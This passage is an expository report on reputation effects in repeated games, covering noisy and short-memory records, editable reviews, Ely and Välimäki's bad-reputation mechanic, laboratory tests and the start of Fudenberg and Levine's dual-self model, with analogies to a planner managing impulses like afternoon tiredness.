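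In the tired-afternoon example, the matching policy is for the planner to rest at four o'clock every time, even on days when the tiredness resists and the hour is wasted. With the same numbers, there would be at most six such days before the work started to go well. The tiredness need not apply Bayes' rule, since a cruder kind of learning would also work if each unexpected rest raised the expectation of rest by some minimum factor and the increase lasted until the next tired afternoon.

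### What newcomers learn

A firm that always works hard may never convince anyone that it is the committed type. Suppose there is an equilibrium in which ordinary firms also always work hard, because customers would desert them after one lapse. Every customer then expects high effort with certainty, so seeing it doesn't change their beliefs about the firm's type. The firm's reputation stays at 0.01 forever, yet everyone trusts it, because customers only need to know that it will work hard. Likewise, an impulse could trust the planner without knowing whether it keeps its promises on principle or from calculation.

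The firm can guarantee itself nearly 2 by always working hard, but the theorem doesn't imply that it will, because it may have other ways to earn as much. *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games* gives a formula for the lowest share of rounds, weighted by discounting, in which a patient player plays the committed action. In the product-choice game, this minimum is one third.

Suppose that in two thirds of rounds the firm makes high effort half the time, which is just enough to make customers willing to trust it, and they do. The firm earns 2.5 on average in those rounds. In the other third it makes low effort, nobody trusts it, and it earns 1. Its overall average is exactly 2, as much as it could get by always making high effort, even though it makes high effort in only one third of all rounds. Any share of high-effort rounds from one third to one can occur in some equilibrium.

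Customers get an average payoff of about 1.33 in the lazy equilibrium, compared with 3 when the firm always works hard. So the theorem protects the long-lived player but does not assure newcomers of good treatment. If the analogy with a mind holds, a planner could benefit greatly from its reputation while keeping its promises to tiredness only some of the time.

### Noise and deliberate randomness

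Newcomers often see only a rough sign of what the long-lived player did, such as a review. Fudenberg and Levine extended their theorem to this case in *Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed* (1992). The simple counting argument fails here because an unlucky bad review can lower a hard-working firm's reputation. But the reputation still tends to rise whenever customers' predictions are wrong, so the predictions can't stay wrong for long.

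Mailath and Samuelson present a later proof by Olivier Gossner that makes this exact. It measures a customer's prediction error in a round by the relative entropy

d = Σ p(y) ln( p(y) / q(y) )

where p(y) is the true chance of seeing sign y when the firm plays like the committed type, and q(y) is the chance that the customer gave it. The expected errors, added up over all rounds, cannot exceed −ln μ_0, which is 4.6 for a reputation of 0.01. When customers see effort directly, each round of distrust involves an error of at least ln 2, or 0.69. Dividing 4.6 by 0.69 gives 6.6, so we are back at six bad rounds.

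Now suppose a good review follows high effort two thirds of the time and low effort one third of the time. A distrustful customer expects a good review with a chance of one half or less, which is not far from the truth. Her error may be as small as 0.057, so the firm may have to endure about 81 bad rounds on average. At δ = 0.99 the floor is then only 0.37, below the 1 that the firm can always get. At δ = 0.999 it is 1.84, well above the 1 that the firm gets in Mailath and Samuelson's example when nobody doubts its type, because this much noise then rules out trust altogether. Noise also wears reputations away in the long run, but a patient player can earn most of its payoff first.

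The 1992 version also covers commitment types that randomise. Suppose newcomers think the firm might be a type that makes high effort with probability 2/3 in each round. Customers are willing to trust at those odds, so an ordinary firm that imitates this type will eventually earn about 2.33 a round, more than the limit of 2 that applies when customers know what the firm wants. *Trust and Betrayals* (2020) makes the general point that a patient player can earn strictly more when opponents think it might be a commitment type that mixes its actions than it could at best earn if they knew what it wanted.

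The same thing happens in the 1990 game with the coin toss, in which newcomers see only U or D and the row player can earn at most 2. If newcomers put some probability on a type that plays D with a chance of 0.6, a patient row player can earn nearly 2.8 by imitating that type. Imitating a type that plays D with a chance of 0.51 would earn it nearly 2.98, and the payoff would approach 3 as that chance fell towards 0.5. The proof that the row player can earn at most 2 assumed that the players face the same game again after each round, but here each move changes the row player's reputation.

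The last fraction of the payoff is very slow to collect. With an initial reputation of 0.01, the row player may need about 230 rounds to persuade newcomers that it plays D with a chance of 0.6. For a chance of 0.51, which is very close to the point at which newcomers change their minds, it may need 23,000. The types can also be hard to believe in. It is easy to picture a cook too proud to serve a bad meal, but not one who mechanically serves a bad meal on 49% of nights. *Trust and Betrayals* proposes an alternative in which every type of long-lived player feels the temptation to cheat. This seems closer to a planner, which is rarely immune to temptation, although the paper concedes that its approach does somewhat worse than models with commitment types when the players move simultaneously.

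### When a reputation is no use

The theorem guarantees the commitment payoff, which is poor in some games. In the prisoners' dilemma with simultaneous moves, newcomers cheat no matter what they expect the long-lived player to do, so the long-lived player would get 0 by committing to cooperate and 1 by committing to cheat. Its commitment payoff is therefore 1, which it already gets without a reputation.

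A reputation therefore helps only if the newcomer's best response depends on what it expects the long-lived player to do now. *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games* gives an example where a subsidy removes this dependence. In its version of the chain store, the incumbent sets its price at the same time as the entrant decides whether to enter. Suppose the entrant gets −0.5 from entering against a low price and 0.5 against a normal one, and a low price costs the incumbent half of its profit in a town that nobody enters. A patient incumbent with a reputation to build then sets the low price at least one third of the time.

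If the government gives each entrant 0.4 for entering, entrants stay out only when they think the chance of a fight is above 0.9, and the incumbent has to fight at least 82% of the time. This subsidy therefore makes the incumbent more aggressive. A subsidy of 0.6 makes entry profitable even in a price war, so entrants always enter and the incumbent never fights, because fighting can't keep them out.

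Some impulses are probably like the entrant with the large subsidy. If cashews taste just as good whatever the planner does afterwards, eating them is the best response to any expectation about the planner, and a record of firmness won't change that, so Thaler had to move the bowl. Reputation may influence tiredness, if tiredness eases when a rest is likely, and it may also influence a fear that fades when one expects to be able to leave.

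Levine and Fudenberg note in their 1989 paper that the order of moves creates another limit. If the stage game is not simultaneous, observers may be unable to tell two of the long-lived player's strategies apart. Mailath and Samuelson illustrate this with a purchase game in which a customer decides whether to buy, and only then does the firm choose its effort. Both get 0 if the customer doesn't buy. If she does, high effort gives each of them 1, while low effort gives the firm 2 and the customer −1. Even if customers think the firm may be committed to high effort, there is an equilibrium in which the firm's payoff is 0. When a customer doesn't buy, no one learns what effort the firm would have chosen, so the next customer has no more reason to buy.

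The chain store game avoids this problem, although its moves are also in sequence. The incumbent's bad outcome is entry, which gives it a chance to fight publicly. In the purchase game, the bad outcome is that no one buys, so the seller has no chance to show how it would act.

The reputation argument does not work for the prisoners' dilemma in which the newcomer moves first. The long-lived player would like a reputation for replying in kind, but when it answers cheating with cheating, it looks just like a player who cheats everybody. The good equilibrium from the previous section still exists, but uncertainty about the long-lived player's type does not rule out the bad one. A dread that keeps someone from ever going to the swimming pool may work in the same way. Because she never goes, the planner cannot show that it would have let her leave after ten minutes.

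### Laboratory tests

Economists have tested these models since the 1980s, mostly in games with a fixed number of rounds. *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model* (Camerer and Weigelt, 1988) used a game in which a lender decides whether to lend, and a borrower who gets the loan repays or defaults. Each game lasted eight rounds with the same borrower, and the experimenters gave a few borrowers payoffs that made repaying the better choice. In theory, ordinary borrowers should imitate them in early rounds and default more and more often towards the end.

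After many repetitions, participants in Camerer and Weigelt's lending experiment played roughly as the theory predicts, except that borrowers repaid for longer and more often than predicted. Camerer and Weigelt could explain this as rational behaviour if lenders came to the laboratory with a "homemade" belief that there was an extra 17% chance that a borrower simply preferred to repay.

Ochs and Neral (1992), in *The Sequential Equilibrium Theory of Reputation Building*, got much the same results with the same payoffs. When they changed the borrowers' payoffs, behaviour shifted systematically, but not in the direction the theory predicts, and they found that no homemade belief of this kind could explain the shift. Their own data also implied a homemade belief of a different size.

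This damages the detailed theory, though perhaps it is not surprising, because some of the theory's predictions are odd. In the last rounds of the chain store game, after a fight, the next entrant must stay out exactly half the time to make an ordinary incumbent indifferent between bluffing and giving in. If an undisturbed town were worth 4 to the incumbent, the entrant would have to stay out only a quarter of the time. The theory therefore predicts more entry when deterrence is worth more to the incumbent, and it is hard to imagine real entrants behaving like that.

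Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994), in *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*, tested the chain store game itself by having one monopolist face eight different entrants in turn. Weak monopolists, who would earn more in any single round by giving in, often fought all the early entrants, even when the experimenters had created no strong monopolists for them to imitate. People apparently suspect that some opponents might be stubborn without being told so, which makes the 1989 theorem's small initial doubt a reasonable assumption when the players are people. But several of the model's more specific predictions failed here too.

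*The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building* (Tingley and Walter, 2011) used the same payoffs and varied the number of entrants. Each defender had a one-third chance of being a type that preferred to fight. The others, the weak defenders, earned 160 by giving in to a challenge, 70 by fighting it and 300 if nobody challenged them. In theory, with eight entrants, weak defenders would fight any challenge in the first three rounds, so nobody would challenge them. With only four entrants, a reputation is worth less, so there should be less fighting and more entry early on.

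The number of entrants mattered little. In the four-entrant game, more than 80% of first entrants challenged, while the model predicts about 36%. The rate was also high with eight entrants, where the model predicts that no first entrant will challenge. Most weak defenders gave in to the first entrant, and they did so more often with eight entrants than with four. After four repetitions of the eight-entrant game, about half still gave in to the first entrant, and those who fought kept fighting until the next-to-last round, longer than was worthwhile.

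Reputation deterred entrants, but later than predicted. From the third round on, they tended to stay away from defenders who had never backed down. In a separate one-round version, weak defenders chose to fight only 8% of the time, so most of the fighting in the longer games was probably meant to build a reputation.

Many participants either regularly fought or regularly gave in. One who regularly gave in advised future players to "Pick whatever option gives you 160 every time." This person had the long-lived role but reasoned like a short-lived player, which is a difficulty for a theory of the mind that defines the planner as patient.

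Grosskopf and Sarin (2010), in *Is Reputation Good or Bad?*, compared games in which short-lived players could see the long-lived player's past choices with games in which they couldn't. Showing these choices rarely hurt the long-lived player, but it helped less than the theory suggests. Concern for other people outweighed concern for reputation when the two conflicted.

In *Verification and Reputational Concerns* (Knutsen 2023), buyers can pay to check quality. Checking gives sellers an immediate reason to behave well, which almost entirely displaces their concern for reputation. Knutsen shows that the overall result can be worse than if buyers could not check.

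In experiments, whether opponents are really short-lived also affects play more than it should in the standard equilibrium. *Information Value and Externalities in Reputation Building* compared one long-lived opponent with a series of short-lived ones, in chain-store and buyer-seller games. The long-lived opponent challenged the reputation builder significantly more often. Reputation builders were more predictable than in the standard equilibrium, so learning how they respond was valuable, and a long-lived opponent can use what it learns in later rounds. A short-lived challenger takes the risk of testing the reputation builder, but only its successors can use the result.

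The chain-store and lending experiments described here all had a known last round, but the 1989 theorem concerns a game without one. In *The Effect of Commitment Types in Repeated Games*, Heggedal and Knutsen (2025) report what they believe is the first laboratory test of the theorem's model. A seller chooses high or low quality while a buyer decides whether to buy. After each round there is a 90% chance of another, which corresponds to δ = 0.9.

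| | Buyer buys | Buyer does not buy |
|---|---|---|
| Seller provides high quality | 90, 100 | 0, 60 |
| Seller provides low quality | 130, 0 | 30, 60 |

In one condition all the sellers are people, and in the other there is a 25% chance that the seller is a computer that always provides high quality. A buyer should buy if she thinks the chance of high quality is above 0.6. Since ln 0.25 / ln 0.6 is about 2.7, an ordinary seller who always provides high quality faces at most two refusals. By the theorem, the seller's payoff is then at least 90 × 0.9², or about 73. Without commitment types, the seller's equilibrium payoff can be as low as 30.

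In a small pilot, sellers averaged 53 without the computers and 76 with them. That is close to what one would expect from the theorem, but the pilot had only two groups of participants in each condition. The full experiment was planned for 90 participants. It ran from May to July 2025, according to its entry in the American Economic Association's trial registry, *The Effect of Commitment Types in Repeated Games* (2025). An update that August recorded that data collection was complete and that the researchers had added a control condition in which both players are short-lived. The entry lists no results.

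## What each newcomer must know, and how reputations fail

A short-lived player remembers nothing of earlier rounds, so it depends on the record, which is whatever it can learn about those rounds when it arrives. The reputation theorem assumes that newcomers see all past play, or an informative sign of it, and interpret it correctly. Real records are often noisy, short, edited or ambiguous. Some of these defects destroy the value of a reputation, while others do surprisingly little harm.

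### The price of noise

Suppose that customers in the product-choice game see only reviews. A firm that makes high effort gets a good review with probability p, and one that makes low effort gets a good review with the smaller probability q. Vong (2026), in *The fragility of reputation effects*, gives the most that the firm can earn when customers know it is an ordinary firm:

max(1, 2 − (1 − p)/(p − q))

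At p = 0.9 and q = 0.3 this is 1.83. Slacking saves the firm 1 in the current round and raises the chance of a bad review by 0.6. To keep the firm working, a bad review must cost it at least 1/0.6, or 1.67, in later business. A firm that always works still gets a bad review one time in ten, so it loses about 0.17 a round to penalties it doesn't deserve, which leaves 1.83.

With rates of two thirds and one third, as in the previous section's noisy example, the penalty has to be 3, and a hard-working firm incurs it a third of the time. That leaves the firm a payoff of 1, which it can get without any trust. Patience doesn't help, because the penalty has to match the temptation however much the firm values the future.

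A patient firm can beat this ceiling and earn nearly 2 if customers think it may be committed. Once its reputation is high, customers blame a bad review on bad luck and keep buying, which also gives the firm a reason to slack.

### Why reputations wear out

In *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (2003, published in *Econometrica* in 2004), Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson proved that under this kind of noise, an ordinary player eventually loses a reputation for actions it would not choose in a single round, such as high effort.

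Suppose the firm's reputation has reached 0.9999 and customers expect an ordinary firm in this position to slack. A bad review is then seven times as likely from an ordinary firm as from a committed one (0.7 against 0.1). One bad review cuts the odds that the firm is committed from 9,999 to 1 to about 1,428 to 1, so customers still trust it. They would stop only after five bad reviews in a row.

The firm therefore loses almost nothing by slacking, and an ordinary firm does slack. If customers instead expected even an ordinary firm to work, reviews would not change their opinion of its type, and slacking would be even safer. At these rates, each round of slacking divides the odds by about 2.8 on average. The firm may work again when its reputation gets low enough to matter, but it is tempted to slack whenever its reputation recovers, and over endless rounds the lapses reveal that it is ordinary.

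This doesn't contradict the reputation theorem, which concerns the payoff counted from the start of the game. At δ = 0.99, the first 100 rounds carry 63% of the weight in the firm's normalised payoff, and the rounds after 500 carry less than 1%. The firm can therefore earn nearly 2 even if it later loses its reputation, but a customer who arrives in round 1,000 gets no benefit from the early rounds. If the theory applies to minds, what happens in late rounds matters more than the payoff from the start, since an adult has already had thousands of tired afternoons.

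Reputations can last if the long-lived player's type sometimes changes. *Impermanent Types and Permanent Reputations* (Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson, 2012) assumes a small chance in each round that the player's type is drawn afresh, as when a restaurant quietly changes hands. Newcomers can then never rule out that a committed owner has just taken over. According to Wolitzky, the player's guaranteed payoff at any point in the game is then the same as if it were starting out with a reputation of ρμ, where ρ is the chance of a change and μ is the chance that a new owner is committed.

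If ρ is 1 in 10,000 and μ is 1 in 100, their product is one in a million. When effort is visible, an initial reputation of that size guarantees the firm a payoff of 1.96 at δ = 0.999, as calculated in the previous section, so even very rare changes are enough to give a patient player this guarantee.

A firm's type can also change too often to sustain a reputation. *Lecture 10* (Wolitzky, 2024) describes a model by Mailath and Samuelson in which customers worry that the firm is inept. If the firm's type never changes, the firm never makes an effort in any equilibrium without randomising. If the type changes every round, the firm again makes no effort, because customers learn nothing about its current type from past reviews. If the type changes at an intermediate rate, there is an equilibrium in which a competent firm always works, provided that effort lowers its payoff by a small enough amount.

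### Short memories

Newcomers may know only about recent rounds. In 2014 Qingmin Liu and Andrzej Skrzypacz analysed games in which customers see only a firm's last few actions, and the firm gains more from exploiting a customer the more she trusts it. Wolitzky summarises the outcome as an endless cycle in which trust builds slowly and the firm then exploits it.

For example, suppose customers can look back three rounds. Trust, x, is the probability a customer assigns to being treated honestly. The firm earns x by being honest and 2x by exploiting her. The table shows an equilibrium when δ = 0.9, 31% of firms are committed to honesty, and the game has been running for a long time.

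| Honest rounds since the last exploitation | Customer's trust | Chance that an ordinary firm is honest now | Ordinary firm's normalised payoff from here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 3 or more | 0.81 | 0 | 0.88 |

A firm with an exploitation on its record can't be the committed type, so customers trust it only as much as they would a firm they knew was ordinary. Trust rises just fast enough to make the firm indifferent between honesty and exploitation. Right after an exploitation, exploiting again is worth 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.8, and being honest is worth 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.844, also 0.8. An ordinary firm always exploits once its record is clean. Customers still trust clean records because 81% of them belong to committed firms.

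Pei (2024), in *Reputation Effects under Short Memories*, found a class of games without such cycles. For example, a seller either customises an order or sends standard goods, and the buyer either keeps the order or returns part of it. Customised goods are hard to resell, so customising might cost the seller 0.3 if the buyer keeps the order and 0.5 if the buyer returns part of it. A seller who finds it worthwhile to rebuild a lost reputation at a cost of 0.5, while buyers are returning goods, would not have given that reputation up when customising cost only 0.3. So no seller repeatedly loses and rebuilds a reputation, and a clean record is strong evidence that the next order will be customised too.

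Pei proves that in such games a patient seller can secure roughly its commitment payoff in every equilibrium, even if buyers see only the previous order. Pei's seller gains less from cheating when buyers trust it, the opposite of the seller in Liu and Skrzypacz's model. In this report's product-choice game, effort costs the firm 1 whether or not customers trust it, so the gain from cheating is the same either way and Pei's theorem does not cover it.

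Giving buyers a longer memory can even make the seller behave worse. Suppose buyers see how many of the last ten orders were bad, but not which ones, and the seller sends standard goods in every tenth order. Every buyer then sees one lapse. She doesn't know where in the cycle she is, so she puts the chance of a lapse in her own order at about one in ten. If she needs to be only 75% sure of customised goods to keep the order, she keeps it, so the seller loses no orders by lapsing.

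With a memory of two orders, the same trick would mean a lapse in every second order, and buyers who expect that would return goods. Pei shows that buyers get close to their best possible payoff in every equilibrium if and only if the memory is shorter than some cutoff.

These newcomers all reason correctly about probabilities, which is a lot to ask of a craving. Mell (2011), in *Re-Thinking Reputation*, assumes much less. In his example, which uses the product-choice payoffs for a college and its students, each student asks about one of the college's last four actions, chosen at random, and expects the college to do the same again. Slacking gains the college 1 now, and for the next four rounds it lowers the chance that students work by a quarter. The students' work is worth 2 to the college, so slacking costs

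0.25 × 2 × (δ + δ² + δ³ + δ⁴)

This is more than 1 when δ is above about 0.74. No student needs to suspect that the college is committed, and the argument does not require an infinite game. When students sample more widely, Mell finds that the college works for a while, then stops and relies on its reputation.

Of these models, Mell's requires each impulse to have the least information. Tiredness that eases or builds depending on what happened on one remembered afternoon would be enough to keep a fairly patient planner honest.

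### Records that the long-lived player can edit

Online sellers sometimes bribe customers to delete bad reviews, or threaten to sue them. *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2023) studies a firm that can erase any of its actions from the record for less than good work costs. Some firms are honest, meaning they always do good work and never erase anything. Customers see the remaining entries, but not how many the firm has erased.

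An honest firm adds a good entry every round, so customers are suspicious of short records. An opportunistic firm can do bad work, erase it and be no worse off than before, so it will do good work only if each new entry improves its prospects enough. Because those prospects have an upper limit, only a limited number of entries can improve them that much. A perfect reputation must therefore come after a limited number of entries.

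But cheats who erase the records of their bad work stay in the market, so customers learn slowly from good entries. The longer firms live, the more entries customers need to see before they trust completely. For long-lived firms, the two requirements are compatible only if some opportunistic firms reveal themselves in the first round. These firms earn almost nothing afterwards. Since opportunistic firms must be willing to reveal themselves, their equilibrium payoff is close to their minmax payoff, even if customers think that most firms are honest.

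Customers do almost as well as if they could tell the two types apart. Pei notes that the model fits eBay, where Nosko and Tadelis found in 2015 that 99.3% of reviews were positive even though many buyers complained to customer service. Buyers' politeness could also explain this pattern.

In a mind, the counterpart would be an excuse. A planner that breaks its promise of a rest can decide afterwards that today didn't count because the phone rang. If making excuses is easier than resting, remembering no broken promises is weak evidence that the planner keeps its promises, and only a long run of remembered rests would be strong evidence.

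### Seeing the act but not the reason

Sometimes a long-lived player wants a reputation for acting only in the right circumstances. A country that wants to deter attacks has to convince its rivals that it will fight if they attack and not otherwise. *Marginal Reputation* (Luo and Wolitzky, 2025) analyses such a game. In each round a short-lived rival attacks or stays peaceful. The defender gets a private signal of what the rival did, then fights or holds back. In the example below, the signal is right with probability 0.9. Later rivals know when the defender fought but not what signal it received.

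This makes the record ambiguous. A defender that has fought half the time may have been responding to attacks or fighting at random, and only the first policy deters anyone. The earlier theorem guarantees almost nothing here because it allows for the worst interpretation that fits the record.

Luo and Wolitzky show that newcomers can sometimes work out why the defender fought from what it wants. Suppose holding back pays the defender 1 after a peaceful signal and 0.3 after an alarm, while fighting pays 0.2 and 0. Fighting lowers its payoff by 0.8 after a peaceful signal but by 0.3 after an alarm. A defender that fights a given share of the time would therefore rather fight after alarms, so newcomers can infer that its fights are responses to attacks. In every equilibrium, a patient defender earns at least about 0.9, its payoff from committing to fight only after alarms, as long as there is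 some chance, however small, that it really is committed.

Now suppose the defender's payoff from holding back is 1 after a peaceful signal and 0.7 after an alarm, while its payoff from fighting is 0.6 and 0. Fighting lowers its payoff by 0.4 after a peaceful signal and by 0.7 after an alarm, so a defender that wanted to look tough would rather fight after a peaceful signal. Rivals know this, so its fights don't deter them. As the chance of a committed type shrinks, the defender's payoff falls to about 0.73, which is what it gets if everyone attacks and it never fights. The favourable result also requires that rivals don't suspect the defender of being another type that fights equally often for no reason.

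Afternoon tiredness has the same structure. The planner might want to rest at four o'clock except when a deadline is real. The tiredness responds only to the missed rest, not to the reason for it. By this argument, the policy could survive a few missed rests if pushing on benefits the planner much more on deadline days than on other days. A planner that is equally tempted every day lacks this protection.

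Announcements offer another solution. *A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2022) models a firm that tells each customer what it intends to do. The customer knows only this announcement and whether the firm kept its word in each earlier round. In the paper's example, high effort with a trusting customer earns the firm 1 on good days and −1 on bad days, which are equally common, so a firm that always makes high effort averages 0. If the firm instead promises high effort on good days and admits to low effort on bad ones, customers stay away on bad days and it earns 0 on those days. Its average is then 0.5. A reputation for honesty is worth more than a reputation for hard work because it lets the firm adapt its effort to the day.

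The guarantee holds in every equilibrium for a patient firm, provided that each action is sometimes impossible, as when a contractor falls ill, and that the firm usually knows this in advance. Without such accidents, the firm gets 0 in some equilibria. Accidents help because they force honest firms to announce each action now and then, so no announcement can prove by itself that a firm is dishonest.

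The result can also fail if customers see the full history of announcements and actions, rather than only whether the firm kept its promises. They then judge the firm on its announcements too, so it must make the ones an honest firm would make, which may not be the most profitable.

### Misread records

Newcomers can have a complete and accurate record and still draw the wrong conclusion. Vong's main result concerns customers who are slightly wrong about what reviews a committed firm would get. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.3, for example, they might believe that a committed firm would get good reviews 91% of the time. They think the firm may be committed, and they are right about ordinary firms.

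No firm can average more than 90% good reviews, so no firm's record quite fits customers' idea of a committed firm. In equilibrium, customers correctly predict how an ordinary firm behaves, so its reviews always fit an ordinary firm better than a committed one, and its reputation declines. A sufficiently patient ordinary firm then earns at most 1.83, as if customers had known its type from the start. This holds even if customers' idea of a committed firm is off by far less than one percentage point.

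The decline can be very slow, however. When an ordinary firm works hard, the log odds fall each round by an average of the relative entropy between the true and the imagined review rates. For the one-point error, this is about 0.0006, so the odds halve roughly every 1,200 rounds. If customers expect 95% good reviews, the odds halve about every 34 rounds. Vong fixes the size of the error and then considers ever more patient firms, so even a tiny error has time to matter. The one-point error would have little effect on a firm with δ = 0.99, but the five-point error would have a noticeable one.

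The direction of the error also matters. Suppose the committed type exerts high effort 51% of the time, and customers again overestimate by one percentage point how often its high effort earns a good review. They then expect good reviews 61.1% of the time. An ordinary firm can match that rate by exerting high effort about 52% of the time, and it then earns nearly 2.5. Vong shows that reputation effects survive whenever the long-lived player can produce the record that newcomers associate with commitment.

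In one of Vong's examples of misreading, people attribute a central bank's low inflation to favourable economic conditions. An impulse could make the same kind of mistake if it put each kept promise down to luck, for example by assuming that a promised rest at four came only because the office was quiet.

### Threats that nobody tests

When players move in turn, the record may never show some of the long-lived player's intentions, as in the purchase game of the previous section. Wolitzky describes the theorem for this case in terms of confirmed best responses. A newcomer's action is a confirmed best response if it is the best reply to some strategy that newcomers can't tell apart from the long-lived player's actual one. The theorem guarantees the long-lived player only what it gets from the worst of these responses. In the purchase game, not buying is one of them, so the guarantee is 0.

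An incumbent that deters entry in the chain-store game rarely has to fight. In the standard model this does no harm, because its reputation stays the same while nobody enters. *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* (Dilmé and Kolb, 2026) adds news about the incumbent's type, such as leaked accounts, that arrives every round whatever the incumbent does. If the incumbent is ordinary, the news gradually erodes its reputation, and it can't repair the damage while nobody enters.

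Suppose an undisturbed town is worth 2 to the incumbent and an entrant gains 1 or loses 1, as in the earlier example. Suppose also that each round's news is a number drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 2, and with mean 1 for a tough incumbent and 0 for an ordinary one. A fight at the point where entrants are undecided doubles a small reputation. The news then takes about five and a half rounds on average to halve it, or somewhat longer because the last piece of news usually takes it below half. A fight therefore gains the incumbent four or five undisturbed towns, or slightly more, which are worth at least 9 if the incumbent is very patient.

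An incumbent with δ = 0.99 could deter entry without the news even if a fight cost it nearly 198, provided the game was long enough. With the news, patience helps only up to a point, and if fights cost too much, entrants come in however long the game lasts.

A planner may find it harder than a chain store to maintain a reputation. The tiredness arises in the same head as the wish to finish the tax return, so information about what the planner really wants probably reaches it all the time.

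### When looking good does harm

In all these cases, a reputation at worst does nothing for its owner, but in the game in Ely and Välimäki's *Bad Reputation* (2003), concern for reputation destroys all the gains from trade. A mechanic serves a series of motorists. Half of the cars need a tune-up and half need a new engine, and only the mechanic can tell which. The right repair gives the motorist 1, the wrong one gives her −2, and staying away gives her 0. A good mechanic has the same payoffs as the motorist. A bad mechanic always replaces the engine. Motorists know which repairs he has done but not what the cars needed.

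Suppose that motorists start out thinking there is a 1% chance that the mechanic is bad, and that good mechanics always do the right repair. Each engine replacement doubles the odds that he is bad, while a single tune-up proves that he is good. Motorists hire him as long as they think the chance that he is bad is at most two thirds. After seven engine replacements in a row the chance is 56%, so they still hire him. After an eighth it is 72%, and nobody hires him again.

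1. Consider a good mechanic who has replaced seven engines in a row and now has a car that needs an eighth. The right repair pays him 1 now and nothing afterwards. A needless tune-up costs him 2 now but proves that he is good, and he then earns 1 in every later round. The tune-up is better if δ is above 3/4.
2. A patient good mechanic will therefore do a tune-up whatever the car needs. It is the wrong repair half the time, so the motorist expects −0.5 from him. She expects −0.5 from a bad mechanic too, so she stays away.
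3. Seven engines in a row are now enough to end his business, so he faces the same temptation after six, and motorists stay away then as well.
4. The same reasoning applies after five engines, four, and so on back to none. Nobody ever hires the mechanic, even though 99% of mechanics are good.

Step 1 assumes that motorists always hire a mechanic they know to be good. Wolitzky reports that without this assumption, motorists may sometimes hire the mechanic, but his payoff still goes to 0 as he becomes more patient.

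This happens partly because the motorists are short-lived, so none will hire a mechanic she doubts just to inform later motorists. Ely and Välimäki show that such losses can be avoided when everyone has long-run aims.

*When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2008) identifies two general conditions for the effect. Newcomers must be free to stay away, and every action that would make them want to take part must have some chance of looking like a bad type's. Adding mechanics who are committed to the right repair solves the problem only if there are enough of them. With these payoffs, motorists will certainly hire if more than a third of mechanics are committed in this way.

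Forgetting does not solve the problem either. *Bad Reputation Under Bounded And Fading Memory*, an extension published in *Economic Inquiry*, considers motorists who know only about recent repairs. The market still collapses if they remember many repairs, and if they remember few, they never learn enough to change their decisions. Reputation does not help at any memory length in between.

Grosskopf and Sarin observed concern for other people in their laboratory experiment. That concern would work against the collapse, which requires a good mechanic to cheat a customer in order to look honest.

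People do distort their choices when the distortion doesn't obviously hurt anyone. In two online experiments by Erlei and Meub (2024), experts could invest in an algorithmic decision aid. When they could build a reputation, highly skilled experts were significantly less likely to invest than less skilled ones. There was no such difference when they couldn't build one.

A planner could fall into the mechanic's trap after a run of real deadlines. If it has skipped the promised rest every day to meet them, one more miss would convince the tiredness that rests never come. So it rests on the day the return is due, and the person is worse off that evening.

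### What a mind would need to pass on

For a reputation to work inside one person, some record of how the planner treated Monday's tiredness must come to mind when the person is tired on Tuesday. The record need not go back far, since one remembered round is enough in some of these models. It must differ clearly between a kept promise and a broken one, because noise does more harm when the two are hard to tell apart. It can leave out the planner's reasons if the planner says in advance what it will do that day and the record shows whether it did.

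The harder requirements concern the planner. It must not be able to revise the trace easily, yet it uses the same memory as the impulse, and people recall their own motives imperfectly. The tiredness must also give way often enough for the planner to show what it does in return, and kept promises must count as evidence about the planner rather than luck.

A sheet of paper would meet several of these requirements better than memory does. In the morning the person writes "rest at four" or "no rest today", and at four she ticks the line if she kept to it. The sheet is short, hard to revise without noticing, and allows for real deadlines. It works only if the tiredness responds to ticks, which may first require some afternoons when she both ticks the line and rests.

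## Changing what the impulse wants now: the dual-self model

A record of kept promises won't restrain an impulse that ignores promises, such as a taste for cashews, but the planner can still change the impulse's immediate payoffs. In the dual-self model that Fudenberg and Levine published in 2006, the planner does this instead of making promises or threats. It gives up some payoff to change what the impulse wants, and the impulse then does what it likes best.

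### One round of the game

The planner moves first in each round and chooses how much self-control to use, which may be none. Any self-control lowers the impulse's payoff from every action that round, but it lowers some payoffs more than others. The impulse sees the result and acts.

The planner bears the loss too, because its payoff is the discounted sum of all the impulses' payoffs. It restrains an impulse only to benefit later ones.

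In Thaler's cashew example, with invented payoffs, eating the nuts gives the impulse 4 and leaving them gives it 1 if the planner doesn't interfere. Leaving them also adds 6 to the next round's payoff, because dinner is better with an appetite. The planner can dwell on the spoiled dinner until the nuts lose their appeal, but dwelling on it is unpleasant whether or not one then eats them.

| Payoff in this round | Impulse eats | Impulse leaves the nuts |
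|---|---|---|
| No self-control | 4 | 1 |
| Self-control | −1 | −0.5 |

The impulse eats the nuts unless the planner uses self-control. The self-control cost of an action is its payoff without interference minus its payoff under the mildest self-control that gets the impulse to choose it. For leaving the nuts, the cost is 1 − (−0.5) = 1.5. At δ = 0.9 the planner gets 4 if it lets the impulse eat and −0.5 + 0.9 × 6 = 4.9 if it doesn't, so it uses self-control. If the cost were 3, self-control would give the planner only 3.4, and it would let the impulse eat.

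In the simplest version of the model, the cost is proportional to what the impulse gives up:

C(a) = γ [max u − u(a)]

Here u(a) is the payoff from action a without self-control, max u is the payoff from the most tempting action, and γ is the utility lost to self-control per unit of payoff given up. Leaving the nuts means giving up 3, so a loss of 1.5 implies that γ is 0.5. The planner leaves the nuts uneaten as long as γ is below 0.8.

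### Two players, one decision

The last calculation treats the impulse as a deduction from the planner's payoff rather than as a player. Fudenberg and Levine prove that this is valid under four conditions: self-control always lowers the planner's payoff, some level of it can bring about any given action, payoffs change continuously, and the planner can get an indifferent impulse to choose the planner's preferred action with a negligible loss of payoff. Every equilibrium in which each impulse does the best it can for itself, whatever has happened before, then matches a solution to a one-person problem in which the planner picks actions and receives u(a) − C(a) in each round. Every solution to that problem also matches such an equilibrium.

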